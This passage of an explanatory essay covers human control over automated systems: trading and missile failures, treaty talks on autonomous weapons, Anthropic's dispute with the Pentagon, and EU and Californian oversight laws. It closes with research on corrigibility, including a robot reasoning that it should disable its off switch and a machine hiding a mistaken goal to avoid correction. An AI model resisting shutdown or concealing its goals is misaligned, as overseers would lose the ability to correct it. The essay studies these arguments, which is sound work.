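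A cap on the total position partly answers Wiener's criticism that failsafe devices are nearly useless against dangers nobody has recognised, because it limits the damage whatever the cause of the error. Knight had taken a narrower approach after a mistake with test data cost it nearly $7.5 million in October 2011. The SEC found that Knight's changes were meant to prevent that exact problem from recurring, and they did nothing to stop a different one ten months later.

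A limit also blocks some legitimate actions, and someone has to set it without knowing what will happen that day. If Knight's cap had been too low, it would have blocked ordinary customers' orders on a busy morning. Limits can also have gaps. Knight had a control on the prices of its orders, but it did not cover orders received before the market opened, which included all 212 that caused the trouble.

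Keeping the Patriot launchers on standby was also a limit, and it would have delayed the response by crucial seconds if a real missile had appeared. The limit failed because the officer lifted it without realising that nothing else was stopping the system from firing. Anyone who can remove a limit therefore needs to see what the machine will do as soon as the limit is gone.

### Making actions reversible

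Making actions reversible gives people more time by postponing the point at which harm becomes permanent. If an agent moves deleted files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, its user has a month to notice a mistake and restore them. After the Flash Crash, when it was far too late to prevent the trades, the exchanges cancelled those made at prices at least 60 per cent away from the prices at 2:40.

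Undoing an action can hurt people who relied on it. Suppose a trader buys a share for $10 during a crash and sells it to someone else for $30. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader still has to deliver a share he no longer owns, and may have to buy another at the full price. Traders who fear this may stop buying in a crash, when buyers are most needed. CME Group therefore asked for uniform standards, set beforehand, for deciding which trades an exchange may cancel. Hamilton (2010) reports that regulators also wanted the procedure to be more consistent and predictable.

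Some actions cannot be undone. A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, but only for a few moments. A company can replace a stolen password, but it cannot take back data that a thief has already copied. People must limit or approve such actions beforehand, so the advice that AI agents should ask the user before every irreversible step makes sense.

### Letting other machines watch

If people are too slow to watch a machine, another machine can do it. CME's software did this in the Flash Crash when it stopped trading at a moment that no human supervisor could have picked. Knight's internal system also detected a sign of trouble, but it could only send emails. A monitor that only informs people helps if the warning comes early enough for them to act and they read it. Knight knew how to build a monitor that could act, because one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns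 for some strategies, but it had not built one for the system that failed.

People must then rely on a second machine, which can have faults of its own. It may halt a system that is working properly, or miss the same danger as the first because its designers made the same assumptions. The identification equipment on the Tornado was supposed to catch the Patriot computer's mistakes, but it had failed without warning the plane's crew. The Defense Science Board noted that this type of equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had made a serious effort to fix it. The people who ran those exercises had years to do so, which a crew with one minute to decide did not.

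## What is meaningful human control over weapons?

People took part in both Patriot shootdowns, so a rule that only requires a person somewhere in the process would not have prevented either. Campaigners against autonomous weapons ask for a stronger rule, which they call meaningful human control. They mean that people, not machines, should keep real control of decisions such as the use of force and remain responsible for them.

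### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in April 2013 through Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what it counted as control, and asked for meaningful human control over every individual attack.

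In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes used two cases to explain the word "meaningful". In the first, a machine uses force with no human control at all. In the second, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer gives a signal, knowing nothing else about the situation. They thought most people would find the first case unacceptable and would not call the second one control in any real sense, so "meaningful" is there to rule out the second case too.

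Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) points out that the CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block what all the others want. Campaigners and many governments have proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and would allow the rest only under such control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) gives the coalition's main reason, which is that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without such control. The statement adds that this control requires users to understand how the weapon functions.

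### Tracking and tracing

Two Dutch-based philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, turned the slogan into a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from an account of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to systems made up of people and machines, and set two conditions:

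- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** its acts lead back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Neither condition explicitly requires a screen or a stop button. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensor finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose a commander sends one over a 10-by-10-kilometre square for half an hour to attack any air-defence radar that emits a certain signal.

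The commander wants to destroy the radars because they threaten his aircraft. He also has reasons to spare civilians and surrendering soldiers, and to call off the attack if a ceasefire begins. The munition responds only to the radar signal. Over an empty desert that may be enough, because the other reasons are unlikely to come up. If the enemy parks a radar next to a clinic, the munition can't respond to this strong reason not to attack, so tracking fails. A soldier who can see the clinic on a video link and abort the dive would restore tracking, because the "system" includes the people.

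Tracing succeeds if the commander chose the square, knows that the sensor detects signals, not people, and accepts that he will answer for the result. It fails if an engineer understands the sensor, an intelligence officer knows about the clinic, and the soldier who launches the munition knows neither. Tracing was doubtful at best when a Patriot battery shot down the F-18, because the officer whose order caused the launch was not thinking about the batteries being in automatic mode.

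One condition can also be met without the other. If a commander knows about the clinic, knows the munition will not respond to it and launches anyway, the attack satisfies tracing but not tracking. The commander is plainly to blame, so a person can be responsible for an attack even when the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

The theory is most useful for finding what went wrong in a case. It is less useful as a rule, because it does not specify how reliably a system must track reasons, or whose reasons count when a commander and the civilians under the drone disagree. Taken strictly, it would also rule out bullets, which respond to nothing after they leave the barrel. A bullet is acceptable because it lands within a second or two, before the situation can change much, whereas the munition has half an hour in which the situation can change.

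### The rival formulas

The US Department of Defense adopted its own wording a few months before Article 36 called for meaningful human control. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires realistic testing and, for many systems, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. A weapon must also finish its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from its operator.

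American delegates defended this wording in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks. They argued that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the task, and that control is the wrong thing to measure. An operator who approves by reflex every strike a weapon recommends might control all its functions and still exercise hardly any judgement. Article 36 had used a similar example, of a person who just presses a button, to support its own term, "meaningful human control". The example shows that judgement matters, but the word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide how much judgement its own weapons need.

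The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in war, requires people to control what a weapon does in a particular attack. In the September 2026 debate, which the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records in an automatic transcript, the ICRC agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. People can control its effects largely beforehand, by limiting the targets, the area, the duration and the number of strikes.

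A rough calculation shows why such limits help. If civilian objects that the sensor would mistake for a target turn up at a rate *r* per square kilometre per hour, the expected number during a mission is

*r* × area × duration

At an invented rate of 0.001 such encounters per square kilometre per hour, the commander's half-hour mission over 100 square kilometres would produce an average of 0.05, or about one in 20 missions. A munition that searches 400 square kilometres for six hours would average 2.4 per mission, and by the end the commander's knowledge of the area would be up to six hours old.

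Limits on targets reduce the rate itself. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would allow autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning but may be full of schoolchildren by the afternoon. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which they would not risk hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

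The Geneva expert group, whose full name shortens to GGE on LAWS (for lethal autonomous weapons systems), looked for wording that all these parties could accept. In the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the central clause begins: "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure the use and effects" of such weapons comply with international law, "in particular IHL". States "should" ensure this through measures that include

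- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- timely deactivation, self-destruction or something similar.

The same draft defines these weapons as ones that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The control it calls for therefore cannot mean that a person approves each target, because a weapon that needed that approval would fall outside the definition. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, delegates had already faced the question in 2025 of whether "context-appropriate" control could be indirect and come before the weapon selects its target. The wording had also become softer since November 2024, when a version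 summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without such control.

### States that reject constant control

At the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the Chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". "Human" can apply to both nouns in the old wording, but the new wording puts it after "control", so it is unclear whether the control has to be human too.

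Israel supported the change because people could easily read the old phrase as requiring continuous human control of a running system. In its view, people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be necessary, and that humans must still make the judgements the law requires.

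Singapore made the most practical objection, in response to a proposal that people should keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It said this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy and that nobody could do it in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. This is right about a single interception. But being able to intervene doesn't require constant control, and an air-defence system may run for weeks. Its crew can switch it to another mode between attacks, or when friendly aircraft are due, even if they can't intervene during an interception.

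Panama and Bangladesh took the other side. Panama wanted to keep human control in the text partly because courts need to know who is responsible if the use of a weapon results in a war crime. Bangladesh noted that the new paragraph let people exercise control "directly or indirectly" and feared that the human role could become merely remote or procedural.

Opponents of constant human control are partly arguing against something their critics do not demand, as the ICRC's position shows. The more important disagreement is about whether the limits are compulsory. The ICRC said that every autonomous weapon needs, at a minimum, all of the listed measures. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Türkiye said on 4 September, according to the UN transcript, that the text does not require "constant direct human control" and sets no legal standard beyond existing law.

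### Is the phrase too vague?

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that much of the phrase's popularity comes from its imprecision, since each government can support its own interpretation. She warned that some interpretations might weaken the existing laws of war, and wanted those laws to serve as a minimum.

After the expert group finished, Russia told a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that human control is important for compliance with the law. It added that each state should choose its own form of control, and said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. A campaigner and a Russian diplomat can therefore both endorse human control while disagreeing about nearly everything it would require.

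A vague legal standard can still work. The laws of war forbid "excessive" harm to civilians, and military lawyers apply that word by comparing cases. But autonomous weapons have few public cases to compare, which is one reason to prefer the ICRC's formula. An inspector can more easily check whether a munition switches itself off after 30 minutes than whether its commander's control was meaningful.

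### What states agreed in 2026

The expert group officially adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group's report describes the weapons it covers, requires control and human judgement so that their use complies with the law of armed conflict, and lists measures for reducing risks and assigning responsibility.

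Human Rights Watch welcomed this but reported that Russia, the United States and other states had weakened the text. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The ICRC had called requirements for testing, predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. A commander who cannot predict what a munition will attack can still exercise judgement before launching it, but has little to base it on.

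Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the report as the basis for a treaty. By then, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. That is about 55 per cent of the parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

The CCW's Review Conference in November therefore ended in a compromise. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing itself to binding rules, according to the Associated Press (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will also recommend its legal force, A News reports, so a binding protocol remains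 possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution, approved a month earlier, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

The states that want a treaty could try to negotiate one outside the CCW, so that no single country could veto it. The rules would probably be stronger, but they would bind only the states that joined, and ThePrint lists both Russia and the United States among the opponents of new binding rules. Both countries take part in the CCW, where they can keep the rules weak.

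### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With no treaty in force, and a US directive that does not forbid autonomous weapons, one supplier, Anthropic, tried to set a limit by contract. Its Claude models were already in use on classified military systems. During negotiations over a $200 million contract, the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*, Anthropic considered present models too unreliable to make lethal decisions by themselves, while the Pentagon held that a private company should not dictate how the military conducts its operations.

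When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* dates the formal decision to 3 March 2026, four days after he had announced it. He used two separate laws, and the courts have treated them differently:

- **California:** Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon in March. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, she remarked that a department with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude". In August she ruled the designation unlawful.
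- **Washington, D.C.:** on 25 September an appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the majority held that this law does not require the supplier to have bad intentions.

The exclusion under the second law therefore remained in force in late November. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*), and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably take the case because it had reversed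 similar rulings before. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had begun to replace Claude. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that all classified AI work would soon run on other models.

Both parties can claim to be defending human control. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that this could lead to deaths. A commander does lose some control if part of his equipment may stop responding to commands without warning. But he knows about a contractual restriction in advance, so he can plan around it or buy something else. The Pentagon may even have accepted a similar restriction. OpenAI says its defence contracts do not allow its technology to be used to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline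 Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A supplier's rule also has to work in practice. In November the testing firm Vals AI showed leading models computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to mark military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that most models, including Anthropic's, did so, and that some also marked civilians. The test involved no weapon, and marking an image is only one step in an attack. Still, the result supports Anthropic's claim that the models are unreliable and casts doubt on whether its terms of use alone can keep them out of targeting.

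### How close is this to what Wiener wanted?

Tracking resembles Wiener's demand that the purpose put into the machine be the one people really desire, but it covers everything the machine encounters after launch as well as its instructions. Tracing addresses his worry about people who use a machine to avoid responsibility, such as the official he imagined pushing the button in an atomic war. The expert group's draft would bar weapons from changing their own mission parameters, which matches his distinction between the preferences a learning machine may alter and the constraints it may not.

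The main difference concerns feedback. A commander who sets the square and the half-hour, launches the munition and hears nothing until it explodes has given a one-way order, like the mechanism in Wiener's music box. On Israel's and Türkiye's readings, this can still count as sufficient control. Wiener might not have ruled it out, but he thought that people who cannot interrupt a machine must be certain of its purpose beforehand. Tight limits on place, time and target help the commander get closer to that certainty by reducing the number of situations to foresee. The adopted report calls for less than certainty, and without the references to predictability and reliability, it gives the commander less help in reaching certainty.

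Engineers could meet Wiener's demand more directly in a slow munition by adding a video link and an abort command, so that the commander could see where it was heading and stop it. An interceptor that has to fire within seconds leaves no time to use them, so its crew must rely on the limits they set before the attack.

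## What do laws that require human oversight demand, and do they work?

Legislators have passed binding rules for civilian systems, though states have not agreed on any for autonomous weapons. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include tools for hiring, credit assessment, education and policing. Older EU data protection law and a new California law on dismissals also give people a role in machine decisions. All three are based on the assumption that people who have the chance to correct a machine will use that chance well.

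### Article 14 of the AI Act

The current oversight rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Providers are the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out.

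The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do. For a company that uses AI to rank job applicants, it would mean roughly this:

- They understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results. A recruiter might notice that it has begun to reject everyone who has changed careers.
- They remain aware of automation bias.
- They interpret the output correctly. They know, for instance, whether a score of 80 is a predicted chance of success or a position among this week's applicants.
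- They can decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They can intervene in its operation or stop it, with a button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

A fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

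Of the five conditions for effective oversight, Article 14 covers information and the means to act in most detail. It does not mention time or workload, though a recruiter with 30 seconds for each applicant can hardly oversee a hiring system effectively. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Automation bias in the AI Act* nevertheless criticises the Act's focus on providers, which it says does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn about automation bias in the manual, but the employer decides how many applications a recruiter must review in an afternoon.

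None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them six days before that date. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into products already covered by EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of these products. Nobody can yet judge Article 14 by its results, so the evidence has to come from older rules and from experiments.

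### When is a human role only nominal?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The law allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but that person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

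The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, since a bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. The EU Court of Justice narrowed it on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated it. The agency argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that applicants would otherwise have no protection, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender could not explain the score.

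The ruling therefore depends on what determines the outcome, regardless of who signs the letter. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. But the Court of Justice did not define "strongly", or say how carefully a lender's employee must consider an application for the decision to count as the lender's own.

California set a similar limit on discipline and dismissal decisions in SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions from 1 July 2027. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must direct a person to corroborate the result, using the data behind it or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If that person cannot corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete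 or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee receives a written notice and can ask for a description of the data about them.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, partly because of what he called its "overly broad restrictions", HR Dive reports. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

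If a warehouse scanner wrongly records a worker as idle, a manager who reviews the worker's productivity score against the scanner's log will find that the two agree. The new law would accept this as corroboration, although a five-minute conversation with the worker might have exposed the error.

Its best feature is that it puts the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring such cases. An earlier draft, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, would have let workers sue for damages themselves.

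The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes half an hour of a manager's time at $50 an hour, it costs $25. Based on the penalty alone, an employer would save money by skipping reviews unless the state caught at least one in 20 skipped reviews. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping reviews less attractive.

### Can people do what the laws assume?

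Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws requiring human oversight mostly cannot work. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about disputed American tools that assess the risk that criminal defendants pose or that children face. Twenty of the 41 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green did not sample the documents at random, so the counts are a better guide to which approaches lawmakers have tried than to how common each one is.

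Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. His criticism therefore applies more to a recruiter deciding whether to override a score than to an engineer who can stop the whole system. He argues that people are bad at telling which results to override. In trials of live facial recognition in London, police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk assessments, but frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They are also often harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who have the same score.

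A judge may have good reasons to detain someone that the score doesn't account for, so a high detention rate does not prove that the overrides were mistakes. The racial difference is much harder to defend. Green also cites studies in which explaining an algorithm's output did not help people use the algorithm better, and sometimes made them trust incorrect outputs more. This is a problem for Article 14, which mentions interpretation tools as one way to help overseers.

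One of Green's own sources is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse, probably because they also had the caller's account of the family to judge from.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up sets of four numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of the return on a loan to give back to the lender. They then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. Each professional saw 12 pairs of people from the first group and chose which person in each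 pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the people they had chosen had performed.

About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics.

The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals were free to choose the other applicant, and the screen showed pluses and minuses beside each characteristic, so they could see when a woman lost points for being a woman.

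Even so, the professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Before making any choices, participants had tended to say they preferred applicants of their own nationality, whether German or Italian, and some professionals overrode the fair AI's advice to suit such preferences. In an earlier account, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), Commission staff wrote that overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice. Blind obedience therefore cannot fully explain why oversight failed to prevent discrimination.

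The payments complicate the result. In the researchers' checks, the generic hiring model was right about 91 per cent of the time and the fair one about 85 per cent, so participants who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow the discriminatory advice. The experiment therefore partly measured whether people would give up money for fairness, but recruiters face the same conflict at work. The researchers held follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants and found that these recruiters put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. Willingness was the most clearly missing of the five conditions, though the participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

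### Who takes the blame?

Green also argues that weak oversight does harm by making a doubtful system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and that it then needs a better safeguard than the judge's belief that it made no difference.

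A human overseer can also protect the people who chose the system from blame. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such an overseer a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The person nearest to an automated system may likewise absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its makers, despite having had little influence over how it behaved. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, whose pilots took over from the autopilot in conditions nobody had trained them for.

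Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief later said, "It wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation." The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

With a system this inaccurate, even careful detectives would make many false arrests. Suppose it produces 100 matches, four of them correct. A detective who accepts those four and rejects 90 per cent of the wrong ones will still accept about ten wrong matches, so about seven in ten accepted matches will point to the wrong person. A second reviewer who was equally careful and made independent mistakes would leave only about one wrong match alongside the four correct ones. In practice, both would be looking at the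 same photographs, and the same resemblance could easily mislead them. The law may also exempt police forces, among other users, from the AI Act's two-person rule.

The detective in Detroit and the safety driver in the Uber crash in Tempe both worked carelessly. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Overseers may deserve some blame, but so may the people who gave them a bad system or an unrealistic task.

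### Replies to the critics

The critics mostly judge oversight by whether it makes decisions more accurate, but it can also give people a way to contest them. A woman refused a bank loan may know that the unpaid debt on her file belongs to someone else with the same name. The reviewer she tells doesn't need to be better than the algorithm at predicting who will repay, and only has to check a fact that the algorithm did not have. *Better together* similarly connects oversight under the AI Act with accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination.

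This is a good reason to keep a human reviewer, but the review is still not enough. Green objects that people must request it after the harm has occurred, that many do not know how, and that a remedy may come slowly. Some people never learn that they have anything to contest, as may happen when a job applicant hears nothing after software ranks them 300th.

Green proposes keeping human judgement but moving the main check from the individual overseer to the institution. A government agency would have to justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision at all, publish its reasons, and get approval from the public or an elected body. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), which followed the Joint Research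 Centre's experiment, also calls for a shift from individual oversight to a system that combines fairer software, training, clear guidelines and continuous monitoring.

Institutions can notice patterns that individuals cannot. A recruiter who rejects one woman sees only her application, but a company that examines 5,000 decisions can see that it hires women at half the rate of equally qualified men. But a council can approve a bad system as easily as a department can buy one, and its approval does not help someone faced with a wrong decision. Institutional oversight therefore works best alongside individual review.

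Green's most useful proposal is that agencies prove that oversight works before they rely on it. They would test how people use an algorithm in a laboratory, first with members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit, and then with the professionals who would use it. They would adopt the algorithm only if people could oversee it and made better decisions with it, and would keep monitoring its use afterwards. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test.

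Such experiments can be expensive, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. A small employer could not afford a large experiment, but its supplier could run one for all its customers. The Joint Research Centre put 1,411 professionals through its experiment in about ten weeks, which is short compared with the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules. A regulator would also learn much more from an imperfect test than from an assumption. Green himself thinks better methods may help, such as asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

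### What would show that oversight is real?

European and British data protection authorities have warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decisions may count as solely automated. The number of overrides is easy to count but can mislead. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong:

| | Wrong results overridden | Right results overridden | Errors left |
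|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewer A | 20 | 80 | 160 |
| Reviewer B | 35 | 5 | 70 |

Reviewer A overrides the system 100 times and looks independent, but leaves more errors than there would be with no reviewer. Reviewer B overrides it only 40 times and removes 30 per cent of the errors. If all errors are equally serious, a reviewer helps only if they override more wrong results than right ones.

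To find this out, someone has to know the right answers. An organisation can plant cases with known errors among the ordinary ones and count how many its reviewers catch, as Anthropic's research vendor did with dangerous commands. It can also compare the results of people alone, the system alone and the two together, and check whether reviewers override the system more often for one sex or ethnic group. To test the stop button, it can tell an operator to halt the system without advance warning and measure how long this takes.

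Other evidence should come from the workplace. An inspector could ask how many minutes reviewers have for each case, whether anyone has suffered for disagreeing with the system, how many people contested its decisions and how many of them won. The inspector should also ask what the organisation changed after discovering an error. A Californian employer whose records answered these questions could readily show that it had complied with SB 947. Signatures on the files would not be enough to prove that anyone had checked the decisions.

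## Can a machine be designed not to resist correction?

A law can require a stop button, but the button is useful only if the machine doesn't interfere with it. Knight Capital's servers and the Patriot computers didn't interfere with theirs, because nothing in their programs concerned their own off switches. A more capable machine might, and since about 2010 AI safety researchers have been trying to design one that wouldn't.

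### Why a machine might avoid shutdown

Suppose a robot scores 1 point for delivering a cup of coffee and nothing otherwise. It estimates a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, so it expects 0.8 points if it leaves the switch alone. Disabling the switch first would remove that risk but make a spill slightly more likely, for an expected 0.98 points. A robot that always takes the action with the highest expected score will disable the switch. It needs no will or fear of death to do this, and it earns no points for survival. Staying on is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, because it serves the goal of delivering the coffee.

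The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in 2008. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) quotes a shorter version by the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In this research, saying that a machine "wants" or "prefers" something means only that it acts as if it ranked that thing higher. The argument applies only to machines that know about their off switch and can affect it. MuZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, meets neither condition, so people alone decide whether it shuts down.

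*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) extends the argument to a machine's goals. If a machine learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it can work out that letting them make the change would work against its current goal. It therefore has a reason to resist the change, and perhaps to hide that its goal is wrong.

A machine may have a reason to do something and still not do it. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a machine may have many goals at once. If the coffee robot also gives weight to people's wishes, it has a reason to leave the switch alone, and nobody can predict whether it will disable the switch without knowing how much weight it gives each goal.

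Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried in 2023 to show that most of the goals a machine might learn would favour staying on. Training tests a machine's goals only in the situations it covers, so they treated every set of goals that fits the training as equally likely. If one of these sets favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the value of being off with the value of a state the machine can return to repeatedly gives a set that favours staying on, provided the machine is patient enough. If there are ten such states, ten sets of goals favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown.

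Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal odds. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake, because it has learned something about theft. This is a convincing argument against equal odds, but designers would still need to know that a machine had learned the right lesson about shutdown. Thorstad accepts that including more shutdown requests in training may help.

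### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it

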